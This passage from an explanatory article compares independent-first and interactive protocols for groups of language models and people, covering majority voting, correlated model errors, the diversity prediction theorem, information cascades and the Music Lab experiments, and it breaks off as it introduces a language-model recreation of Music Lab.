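# Independent-first versus interactive protocols for AI debate and deliberation

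## What the two kinds of protocol are

When several people or AI systems work on the same question, a protocol sets when they may see each other's answers. Under an **independent-first protocol**, every participant records an answer, estimate or argument before seeing anyone else's. Under an **interactive protocol**, participants see and respond to each other's contributions, either from the start or after a first round of separate work. Committees and expert panels have used both for decades. Since 2023, researchers have also applied them to groups of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In that research, an "agent" usually means one running copy of a model with its own instructions.

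Suppose three agents, A, B and C, must say whether a bridge repair will finish by the end of June. A puts the chance of a delay at 80%. B and C each put it at 45%, so both lean slightly towards "on time". If each agent writes down a verdict and seals it, "on time" wins two to one. If they speak in turn and A goes first, A says "late". That is enough to change B's answer to "late", and C, having heard "late" twice, agrees. The group answers "late" unanimously. If B and C speak before A, both say "on time", which then has a majority whatever A says. The agents start with the same private opinions in all three cases. It isn't obvious which group answer is better. A may have read a notice from the contractor, in which case B and C were right to follow, or A may just be too pessimistic about bridge repairs.

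Real models behave in a similar way. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit to language models that newer ones have since overtaken, and asked who was at fault. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered simultaneously, without seeing each other's verdicts, they agreed in the first round on 66% of the disputes. First-round agreement rose to nearly 90% when Claude went first and GPT-4.1 could read its verdict, but was about 40% when GPT-4.1 went first. With a third model in the conversation, GPT-4.1 moved more than 70% of the disputes towards clearing the person who had posted them if it spoke first and Claude spoke last. The effect disappeared if Claude spoke second. The experiment shows that speaking order changes verdicts, but it can't show whether it makes them worse, because these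 disputes have no answer key.

### The choices a designer makes

A full description of a protocol has to settle six points, and authors often leave some of them out.

One difference between protocols is whether they include an **independent round**, a stage in which participants work without communicating. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) specify that their five agents answer "independently" only in the sense that they exchange no messages. Such answers are not necessarily statistically independent. Copies of one model tend to go wrong on the same questions, often with the same wrong answer (**correlated errors**), even when they can't see each other's answers.

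The designer also decides whether to collect verdicts, probabilities, evidence or arguments. This choice can change the outcome even without any discussion. The majority verdict of A, B and C is "on time", by two to one, but their average probability of a delay is 57%, which gives "late".

Protocols also differ in the timing of the exchange. In a **simultaneous exchange**, all participants write at once in each round and see only earlier rounds. In a **sequential exchange**, they write in turn, and each sees everything written before. The first round of a simultaneous exchange has no earlier round to draw on, so it is an independent round even if the designer doesn't think of it as one, unless the design assigns participants positions to defend. A sequential exchange has no independent round unless someone adds one. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, ran sequential debates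 in which three agents spoke four times each, and they point out that only the first of the twelve messages came from an agent that had read nothing by the others. They also distinguish speaking order, which affects what later speakers write, from the order in which an agent reads finished answers, which can be shuffled without changing those answers.

Participants may not see everything the organiser collects. They may see each other's answers, a count of answers, the reasons, the names of the speakers, or some mixture. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a panel of model agents based on the Delphi method, an older procedure for questioning human experts separately and anonymously. A mediator sends the agents summary statistics and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing views to anyone. The forecasting system in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) withholds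 the numbers. Each agent produces a probability and an argument that cites documents, but the other agents receive only the argument and the documents, so that they do not converge merely because they saw each other's probabilities. Hao and colleagues test the effect of what agents see. Starting from the same first answer, an agent reconsiders after seeing its peers' answers, their answers with reasons, or nothing from them. The last condition is a **solo control**, which is needed to distinguish changes of mind caused by peers from those that would have followed any request to think again.

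Papers count rounds of debate differently. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) write y(i, t) for the answer of agent i after t rounds of exchange, and V for the voting rule. A plain vote applies V to y(1, 0), …, y(N, 0), the answers that the N agents gave alone. In each round of debate, every agent reads the previous answers of the agents it is connected to and writes a new one. After T rounds, the protocol applies V to y(1, T), …, y(N, T). A majority vote is thus a debate with T = 0. Other papers call the unaided answers "round 1", so a "two-round debate" may contain one exchange or two. Some designs fix T in advance, while others, like the Reddit experiment, stop as soon as the agents agree or reach a limit.

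The last part of a protocol is the rule that determines the group's answer. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) compares three families of rule. Consensus rules end the discussion once half, two thirds or all of the agents agree. Voting rules let the agents talk for a set number of turns and then choose among the final answers by single vote, ranking, approval, or distributing up to 25 points each across the options. In the third family, a judge decides. Numerical answers also need a rule for combining them. The mean of the three bridge estimates is 57%, but the median is 45%, which puts the group back at "on time".

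*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) sorts 151 designs for debate among language models by choices of this kind. The designs come from 141 studies from 2023 to mid-2025. Some designs combine options or leave a choice unspecified, so some rows don't add up to 100%.

| Choice | Share of designs |
|---|---|
| Timing of the exchange | simultaneous 47.0%, sequential 42.4%, alternating between the two 8.0% |
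| Form of the messages | word for word 86.1%, summarized 10.6% |
| Who settles the answer | the agents together 52.3%, a judge 39.1%, agents first and a judge if needed 4.0% |
| Rule (97 designs that implement one) | majority vote 46.4%, consensus 20.6%, a judge's reading of the arguments 13.4%, scoring 10.3%, weighted vote 5.2%, average 4.1% |

Motger and colleagues conclude that designers mostly follow convention and seldom test one option against another. They also found no agreed definition of "multi-agent debate". Some authors require the agents to reach a consensus, some do not, and some put a judge in charge.

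### Two standard designs

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out one of the founding procedures. Several copies of a model first solve the problem alone. A program then pastes the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt and asks for an updated response. This step can be repeated any number of times. Most of the paper's experiments used three copies and two rounds.

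Their worked example is a school math problem about a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Working alone, one agent answered 225 gems and another gave the correct answer, 595. After reading the other solution, the first agent corrected its number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. After one more exchange, it answered 595. In its final message it said only that it agreed with the other agent, so a reader cannot tell whether it found its own mistake or just deferred.

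Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatEval*, gave their agents a different job, that of referees who decide which of two chatbot replies is better. Each referee has a persona, such as a critic, a psychologist or a member of the general public. The system comes in three versions:

- In the *one-by-one* version, which is the default, the referees speak in a fixed order and each reads what the earlier speakers wrote.
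- In *simultaneous talk*, all referees write at once. The program holds their messages back until the round is over and then adds them to everyone's history, which removes the speaking order.
- *Simultaneous talk with a summarizer* works the same way, except that an extra model condenses the messages before the referees see them.

No version requires the referees to agree. A majority vote settles a comparison, and an average settles a score.

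In one published transcript of the one-by-one version, three referees, Alice, Bob and Carol, compare two replies to a question about coping with stress. Alice prefers the second reply because it has more detail. Bob agrees with Alice, then adds that the first reply is more concise. Carol weighs detail against concision and finds the replies equally good. The group reaches the same verdict, which matches that of the human annotators. The discussion may well have helped, but we can't tell from the transcript what Bob or Carol would have said alone, or whether either would have thought to judge the replies on detail.

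A protocol can therefore include both independent answers and debate. In Du and colleagues' procedure and in simultaneous talk, agents answer independently and then interact. The one-by-one design is the only one in which just one agent answers unaided. People disagree about whether every participant should commit to an answer before discussion starts, and about what interaction, if any, to allow afterwards.

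### Three uses

In the simplest case, a panel combines separate answers. Researchers now use panels of language models to grade other models' output, deciding each case by majority vote. Forecasters similarly combine probabilities. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three models each made a forecast alone, then read all three forecasts with their reasoning and revised their own. The group's forecast was the median at both stages, so the experiment shows what the second stage changed. The Model Council feature in Microsoft's Copilot assistant has no such exchange. It runs the same question through GPT and Claude at the same time, keeps both full reports, and adds a summary of where they agree and differ, but leaves the user to combine them.

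In **multi-agent debate**, language-model agents exchange answers and reasons over several rounds, and then a vote or other rule decides the group's answer. The agents share the goal of answering correctly, so each is meant to drop a bad answer. Researchers disagree about how much the rounds improve on a vote taken before them.

**Judged debate** serves a different purpose, helping people oversee AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided. Two debaters argue for opposing answers, and a separate judge, human or model, decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a zero-sum game. Both agents see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, and the judge names a winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the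 judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. If Alice switched to Hawaii partway through, she would lose, because changing an answer counts as conceding. Multi-agent debate, by contrast, depends on agents being free to change their answers.

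The choice between separate and interactive work also arises in judged debate, in a different form. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish judged debate from debate that ends in a vote among the agents, and use a format with a proposer and a critic. The proposer writes a solution. The critic reads it and commits to "agree" or "disagree" before either side makes a speech, so it has seen the answer but not the case for it. Both then speak at the same time for two rounds, neither may switch sides, and the judge rules on the solution. A judged debate can also include a group decision. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) replaces the single judge with a panel and varies its size, its diversity and the rule that combines its verdicts.

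### What each side hopes for

Supporters of separate answers hope that different participants will make different mistakes, which a vote or an average can cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) states the intuition for panels of language models that a majority should be more reliable than any one model if the models come from different providers and learned from different data. The separate round also records what each participant thought before anyone could influence it, and it takes little computation. Choi and colleagues raise the possibility that most of the benefit comes from having several answers to combine, in which case a simple vote may be enough and the extra messages only use up computing time.

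Supporters of discussion point out that a vote can select only from the answers already proposed, and that it gives an agent that has spotted the decisive error no more weight than one that has guessed. They hope that agents who read each other's reasoning will find mistakes, pool facts that only one of them holds, and sometimes reach an answer none of them began with. Du and colleagues call this a "society of minds", after a book by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Irving and colleagues base their case for judged debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, so that a judge weaker than both debaters can still pick the honest one. They present this as something to test.

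If A has read the contractor's notice about the bridge, a sealed verdict lets that knowledge affect only one of the three votes, and B and C never learn of it. In a discussion, A could tell them about the notice, but if there is no notice, A could just as easily spread pessimism. The result therefore depends largely on whether the protocol shows B and C A's reasons, and whether they can tell a good reason from a confident tone.

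## What separate answers are worth

When A, B and C each give a verdict on the bridge repair without seeing the others', any gain over a single forecaster comes from combining their answers. That gain depends on how good each answer is and how often the participants are wrong on the same questions.

### Counting votes

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet studied how reliable a majority is when a question has two possible answers. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out his result, the **Condorcet jury theorem**, in modern form. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority of an odd-sized group is right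 rises toward 100% as the group grows.

Take five voters who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The sum is 0.837, so the group is right about 84% of the time. With eleven such voters, that rises to 92%. By the same arithmetic, majority voting lowers accuracy when each voter is right less than half the time. If each of the five is right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time.

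A secret ballot does not make voters independent in the sense the theorem requires. Jurors who never speak to each other may still have heard the same lying witness, learned the same faulty method or sat in the same overheated room. The encyclopedia entry calls these common causes, and they usually make people right or wrong together.

Suppose a fifth of questions are misleading, and each voter is right 10% of the time on those and 85% of the time on the rest. Each voter's average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of five voters who never communicate is now correct on 78% of questions instead of 84%. A majority of a million voters would be correct on about 80%, because it would get nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every misleading one wrong. The entry therefore rejects the idea that huge groups are infallible, though it defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to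 do better.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit for language models whose errors share a common factor. If each model is right with probability α, and ρ is the correlation that the factor induces, the error rate of a majority vote approaches Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ) as more models vote, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 0.7 and ρ = 0.4, the limit is about 20%.

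### Averaging estimates

For numerical estimates, correlation has a simple cost. Let n judges make errors that average zero, each with variance σ², and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances and divides the total by n²:

Variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Independent judges would give σ²/n. The correlated panel is therefore as precise as a smaller panel of independent judges, whose size is the **effective number**:

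Effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent judges. A hundred are worth about 3.3, so the last ninety add only slightly more than half an independent judge. If the correlation is ρ, no panel can be worth more than 1/ρ independent judges. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies the variance formula to votes, scoring each vote 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so σ² becomes p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a vote is right.

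The effective number measures scatter, not any bias the judges share. The social scientist Scott Page writes the expected squared error of a crowd as B² + Var/n + Cov × (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of judges and B, Var and Cov are their average bias, variance and covariance. Adding judges shrinks only the middle term. If every judge underestimates repair time by five weeks, their average will also be five weeks too low.

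Pairwise correlations also don't determine exactly how often a majority will be right. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) points out that the accuracy of three voters also depends on how often all three are correct at once. The paper therefore assumes a particular distribution of difficulty, under which majority accuracy falls steadily from Condorcet's value for independent voters, 3p² − 2p³, to that of a single voter, p, as the correlation rises from 0 to 1. Its own data lie near the single-voter end of that range. Trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, against 64.9% for three independent voters of the same individual accuracy.

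### The diversity prediction theorem

The variance formula concerns what happens on average over many questions. Page's **diversity prediction theorem** holds for any single set of estimates. If s₁, …, sₙ are the estimates, c is their average and θ is the true value, then

(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the estimates, which is their average squared distance from the mean estimate. Suppose a bridge repair takes 12 weeks and three people guess 8, 11 and 20. Their squared errors are 16, 1 and 64, which average 27. The mean guess is 13, and the squared distances from it are 25, 4 and 49, which average 26. The crowd's squared error is therefore 27 − 26 = 1.

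Since diversity can't be negative, the squared error of the average guess is never larger than the average squared error of the individual guesses. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) notes that this conclusion, which is weaker than the theorem itself, also holds for many other measures of distance from the truth, as long as they are strictly convex. The average guess can still be worse than the best guesser's, but it is often impossible to identify the best guesser in advance.

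Seeking diversity for its own sake can make a group less accurate. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the equation. In the example, if the third person guesses 32 instead of 20, diversity rises from 26 to 114, but the average individual error rises from 27 to 139, so the crowd's error rises from 1 to 25. A group benefits from guesses that miss in different directions, but a wild guess on one side pulls the mean away from the truth.

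### Errors of models that never communicate

It is easy to keep language models from reading each other's answers, but they may still make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how far errors coincide across more than 350 models. They used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from 349 models on Hugging Face's public leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's Helm, with more than 12,000 questions on each. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

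Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. On Hugging Face the average was 42%, where random choice among the wrong options would give 13%. On Helm it was 60%, against 33% by chance. Two Helm models from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed. Some agreement above chance is expected, though, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. People who fall for a trick question also tend to pick the same wrong answer.

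The study also found that, with the other measured features held equal, two models from the same company matched on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across different companies and architectures. This effect was stronger on Helm, where one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model went with about 5.5 points more agreement. Training may be making good models more alike, but good models also fail mainly on hard questions, where one wrong option may be unusually attractive or the answer key may be mistaken. Either would raise agreement even if the models were not becoming more alike.

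Those models are now old, but a 2026 study still found strong correlations. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes. The majority was right on 72% of the items, while a simulation that kept each model's error patterns but made the votes independent predicted about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy added only 0.2 percentage points.

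The paper estimates that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. That comparison favours people somewhat, because the "correct" label was the majority view of 100 annotators. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a wider gap in forecasting. Over 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so this comparison is rough too. A surprising event also pushes the errors of both people and models in the same direction.

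### Copies of one model and panels of different models

A designer can get several answers by sampling one model repeatedly, since its output varies from run to run, or by asking different models. A majority vote over one model's samples, known as self-consistency, removes occasional slips, but a misconception built into the model tends to reappear in most samples. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs with 50 samples per question. When at least 80% of the answers from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, agreed on a graduate-level science question, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

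Letting a model reason before it answers reduces errors but makes the remaining ones more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, which kept the weights the same. On a set of math problems, two wrong answers from the larger model matched 30% of the time with reasoning off and 49% with it on. The rate rose in all ten comparisons. But the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting on the math problems recovered about a quarter of the available improvement in either mode.

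Different models make more varied errors than copies of one model. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found an average correlation of 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 across families. On a 2024 mathematics competition, 32 samples of one model reached 43%, with almost no improvement after the eighth. One answer each from four different models reached 70%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the exact gap is uncertain. But panels of different models also scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher when Liu matched the panels for size and individual accuracy, which suggests that the variety of errors explains much of the advantage.

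*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a smaller benefit. Samples from the best model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for a panel of six comparably good models, yet three answers from the panel beat three from the single model by only 2.7 points on average. When Chen tried all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models, regardless of quality, two weaker models could outvote a strong one, and the majority did worse than the trio's best member by an average of 10 points on hard questions and 2 on easier ones.

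A large panel can still be useful when few of its votes are independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product labels with 21 judge configurations, some of which differed only in their prompt. Their votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, yet the panel beat every individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on questions about Colombian law, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Choosing the best model in advance requires a set of questions with known answers. A designer without such a set may reasonably prefer the panel, provided its members are of similar quality.

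Model families are a crude guide to variety. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that each judge whether a claim is true. Their concern is false agreement, where both accept a false claim and nothing alerts the user. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

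If two models each have an error rate of 20%, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% instead cuts it to 6.8%. In the data from 15 models, choosing partners from different families lowered the correlation by the same amount, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

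Average error correlations from several of these studies show the same ordering, although the differences vary a good deal:

| Study | Task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | math, science and general knowledge | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| *SynthAVE* | product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | true and false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

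Pairwise correlations also underestimate how often every model fails on the same question. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 math problems, and all 67 were wrong on the same 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Chen also used 79 graduate-level science questions. In multiple-choice form, practically every question was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen asked the same questions without the options, every model failed on the same ten. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often a whole panel fails on open questions.

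### What an independent round preserves, and what it cannot create

*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the independence a group loses before any interaction, because its members share a model, from the independence it loses through interaction. It argues that the first loss calls for a change of model and the second for a change of protocol. An independent round is a change of protocol. It stops participants from making each other's errors more alike through discussion, which can also narrow their range of views, but it leaves the errors they bring with them as correlated as before.

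The round also shows which models agreed, which is informative even when their errors are correlated. Liu's panel of four models gave unanimous answers to 85% of a set of math problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On graduate-level science, only 77% of unanimous answers were right. Liu inspected the shared mistakes and found conventions that every model had applied, such as giving a quantity in the textbook's usual unit. Unanimity is therefore much weaker evidence in some subjects than in others, though a split panel is a good reason to check the answer again.

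Separate answers also keep minority views on record, although a vote may discard them. For 98.4% of the questions on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, 14 percentage points more than the majority did. To recover the correct answers that the majority missed, someone would need a way to check the answers or a reason to trust one model over the others on a given question.

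If every recorded answer is wrong, a designer has to bring in a participant with different knowledge, supply new evidence or let the group discuss the question. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, try a simpler approach with copies of one model. They sample more answers than they need and start the debate from a varied selection. This makes the selection more likely to include a correct answer, but only if the model produces one.

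## Information cascades when earlier choices are visible

An independent round stops participants from copying each other. Without one, each participant can have good reason to copy earlier choices, and the group can end up ignoring most of what its members know. Economists call this an **information cascade**. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the standard model. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year, in which people choose from a continuous range of options and only the exactly right one is rewarded.

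### How a cascade starts

Suppose several forecasters announce, one after another, whether a bridge repair will be late. At first, "late" and "on time" are equally likely. Each forecaster has one private piece of evidence, or signal, that is correct 70% of the time, and the signals err independently. Each forecaster hears the earlier announcements but not the signals behind them. Nobody gains by agreeing with the others, and a forecaster who finds both answers equally likely flips a coin.

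Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A signal of this quality multiplies the odds of the answer it favours by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3.

A goes first and has only one signal to go on, so A's announcement reveals that signal to everyone. If B's own signal matches it, B makes the same announcement. Otherwise, the two signals cancel out and B flips a coin.

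Suppose A and B have both said "late", and C's own signal is "on time". C knows that A's signal was "late". B's was either "late" as well, or "on time" followed by a coin that came up "late". If the repair will be late, the probability of two "late" announcements is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595. If it will be on time, the probability is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195. The announcements therefore favour "late" by about 3 to 1. C's signal multiplies those odds by 3/7, which leaves about 1.3 to 1 in favour of "late", so C should say "late" whatever its own signal.

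D can work this out, so D learns nothing from C's announcement. D is therefore in the same position as C was and also says "late", and so does everyone after D. If A and B had disagreed, their announcements would have cancelled out, and C would have been in the same position as A.

With the same numbers, the probability that a correct cascade has begun after two forecasters is 0.595, and the probability that a wrong one has begun is 0.195. In the remaining 0.21 of cases, the process starts again with the next pair. The eventual share of cascades that are wrong is therefore 0.195/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%. Fewer than one line in a thousand still has no cascade after ten forecasters.

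Eleven forecasters with the same signals who vote in secret get a wrong majority only about 8% of the time. A line of a thousand does no better than a line of eleven, because everyone after the first pair to agree adds nothing. The same calculation for other signals gives:

| Reliability of each signal | Wrong cascade | Wrong majority in a sealed vote of eleven |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37% | 25% |
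| 70% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 14% | 1% |
| 90% | 6% | under 0.1% |

Breaking ties with a coin flip accounts for part of the gap. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the model in which a person whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own signal. B's announcement then always reveals B's signal. When signals are 70% reliable, wrong cascades fall to about 16%, which is still twice the error of the sealed vote.

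Everyone in the line is acting sensibly. By copying the first two when they agree, C lowers its error rate from 30% to about 26%. But a copied choice tells D and later agents nothing about C's own signal, and C has no reason to take that loss into account.

A cascade is also easy to break. It contains the evidence of at most two people, however many have joined it, and later forecasters know this. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one piece of public evidence, slightly weaker than a private signal, is enough to make the next person consult their own signal again. In their simulation with 75% reliable signals, 81% of lines of people had settled on the right answer by the thousandth person. Adding an average of one public signal per thousand people raised that to 86%, and ten per thousand raised it to 98%.

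In this model, if the best-informed person goes first, the second defers immediately, and so does everyone else. If the first person is slightly less accurate than the rest, the second still uses their own signal, and everyone after the second person is better off. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a group might do best to hear its most accurate members last, though they doubt this order would arise by itself.

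### Publishing the evidence, or delaying the choices

Suppose each forecaster announces their signal as well as their verdict. Nothing changes until the point where a cascade would begin. After that, C may still say "late" despite a signal of "on time", but D now hears C's signal and can count it. Enough contrary signals will change the verdict of later forecasters. The eleventh forecaster knows the ten earlier signals and their own, goes with the majority, and is wrong about 8% of the time, the same error rate as a sealed vote of eleven. As more forecasters are added, the error rate approaches zero.

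Announcing a probability can also reveal a private signal. If A's signal is "late", A announces a 70% chance of "late", and B, whose signal agrees, announces 84%. If C's signal is "on time", C announces 70%, and D can infer C's signal from the drop. D could not have done so if C had only answered "late". Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof by Lee that behaviour generally converges on the correct action when people can choose from a continuum of actions. Wrong cascades therefore depend on answers that are too coarse to reveal the evidence behind them.

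Both remedies assume that people report honestly and that listeners can judge the quality of a report. Bikhchandani and colleagues chose to model visible actions partly because actions may be more credible than words. If a speaker makes up reasons to fit a copied verdict, publishing the reasons adds no evidence. It may even mislead listeners, who could count the copied verdict as a second opinion.

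A group that can exchange only verdicts can still delay revealing them. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a group may do better if the first n choices stay hidden until all n people have chosen, which makes those choices an independent round. If ten forecasters choose in private and the organiser then publishes their verdicts, the eleventh has the evidence of all eleven. However, each of the ten is wrong 30% of the time, and some could have been slightly more accurate by copying. That lost accuracy matters if forecasters have to live with their own choices, as patients and investors do, but not if the ten are there only to produce a group answer.

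People who act more than once could in principle use their early choices to share their private information. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) describes an experiment in which group members repeatedly guess the colour of an urn from private draws that are 60% reliable. If members see each other's guesses but not each other's draws, they could each guess the colour they had just drawn in every period except the last. Everyone would then know all the draws from those periods when making the final guess. This would take some discipline, since members would have to base their earlier guesses only on their latest draw and ignore what they had already learned.

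### What people do in the laboratory

In 1997 Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in an experiment. Participants guessed one at a time which of two urns the experimenters were using, after seeing one private draw and hearing the earlier guesses. When the early guesses made copying rational, most groups fell into a cascade, which seemed to support the theory well.

Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, then tested whether people copied because they were applying Bayes' rule, as the theory assumes. They found little evidence of this. A simple habit of following one's own signal explained participants' choices much better than Bayes' rule did.

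*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 such experiments to estimate which choice paid best in each situation. A rational player should drop their own signal as soon as it is more likely wrong than right, but the average player did so only when the odds against it passed 2 to 1. In situations where the evidence favoured following others over one's own signal, players earned 53% of what they could have earned, which Weizsäcker describes as only slightly better than choosing at random. In a comment on the paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) object that the method estimates the quality of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had fixed it and told the players. This can make rational behaviour look irrational. The objection weakens the formal test more than the general finding, which agrees with Huck and Oechssler's.

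A bias towards one's own signal hurts the person but helps the group. In the bridge example, C faces odds of only 1.3 to 1 against the private signal, so the average player in these experiments would stick with it, and D would learn something from C's choice. If B also follows the private signal when the evidence is evenly balanced, the odds against C's signal rise to 7 to 3. This is just over the average player's threshold, so C would copy, but a slightly more stubborn C would not. If every forecaster held out until one answer was three announcements ahead, only about 7% of cascades would be wrong. The standard model therefore probably exaggerates how often people lock in on a bad answer, at least when they have some evidence of their own and know roughly how good it is.

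### Songs with and without download counts

In the urn experiments, a small number of people choose in turn between two options. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran a much larger experiment, Music Lab, on musical taste. Visitors to a website could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. The site placed each visitor in one of several parallel "worlds". In the independent world, nobody could see what others had downloaded. In the eight influence worlds, visitors saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs scattered over a grid and then with a list that put the most downloaded songs at the top.

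The question of which song is best has no correct answer, so the independent world serves as the benchmark. The influence worlds had bigger hits and bigger flops than the independent world. Which songs became hits also varied more from world to world, as a song could owe its success to a few early visitors. Both effects were stronger with the sorted list.

Later work found that these herds partly corrected themselves. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeats a reanalysis by the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt that splits the choices in each influence world into an earlier and a later half. The rank correlation between songs' downloads and their popularity in the independent world rose from 0.63 in the earlier half to 0.77 in the later half with the grid, and from 0.58 to 0.66 with the sorted list. The correlation rose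 in 15 of the 16 worlds.

*Self-correcting dynamics in social influence processes* (2019) explains how this can happen. Many people choose the popular option, but some choose the one they think is best. Their choices narrow the gap in popularity, which gives later people a reason to deviate too. In a new experiment that ran until the trials settled, the better option eventually dominated in every trial. This correction requires some people to keep following their own judgment over the crowd's. The bridge forecasters can't recover this way, because nobody in that model deviates once a cascade starts.

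### Thirteen populations of language models

Hashemi and colleagues wanted to know whether language models supply such dissenters. In an October 2026 paper, they recreated Music Lab with 168,480 agents, 12,960 from each of 13 models. A music-generating program wrote 48 new songs, so that none could have been in the models' training data. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It chose four songs from a list of titles, read their lyrics without hearing the music, and said whether it would recommend each one. Every recommendation raised the song's count before the next agent took its turn.

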